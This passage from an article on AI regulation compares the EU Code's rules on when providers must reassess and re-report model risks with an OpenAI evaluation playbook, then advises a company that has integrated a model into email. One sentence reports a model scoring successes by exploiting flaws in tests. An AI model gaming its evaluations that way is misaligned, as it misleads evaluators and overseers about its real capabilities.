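Under the Code, a provider must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions in which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider must update its report. Other possible triggers include further training, additional tools, more computing power per task, a material change in how the model is used, and serious incidents or near misses. If the provider makes a deliberate change that undermines its explanation, it must finish a full risk assessment before releasing the change. It can retest selectively, without repeating parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. Providers must also update the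 report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed.

Much depends on what counts as "material", and the Code sets no numerical threshold for it. The Code also allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known difference that could materially increase the risk. This avoids a lot of repeated work, but scores depend on the harness, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears.

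The Code is stricter about time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, including design and analysis, whereas Apollo Research had three days with Astra. CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, believes the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

The playbook is stronger on interpreting results. OpenAI wants evaluators to report how they looked for cheating and how confirmed cases affected the score. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the tests. But the playbook has no rule for when a changed system needs a new evaluation.

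The maintenance company can't rely on its provider to fill that gap. The Code requires providers to document only what they know about how their models fit into other systems, and a provider may never learn that a customer has connected its model to email. The company therefore has to test its own integration. It should also ask the provider for advance notice of model updates and keep checking the endpoint for unannounced ones.
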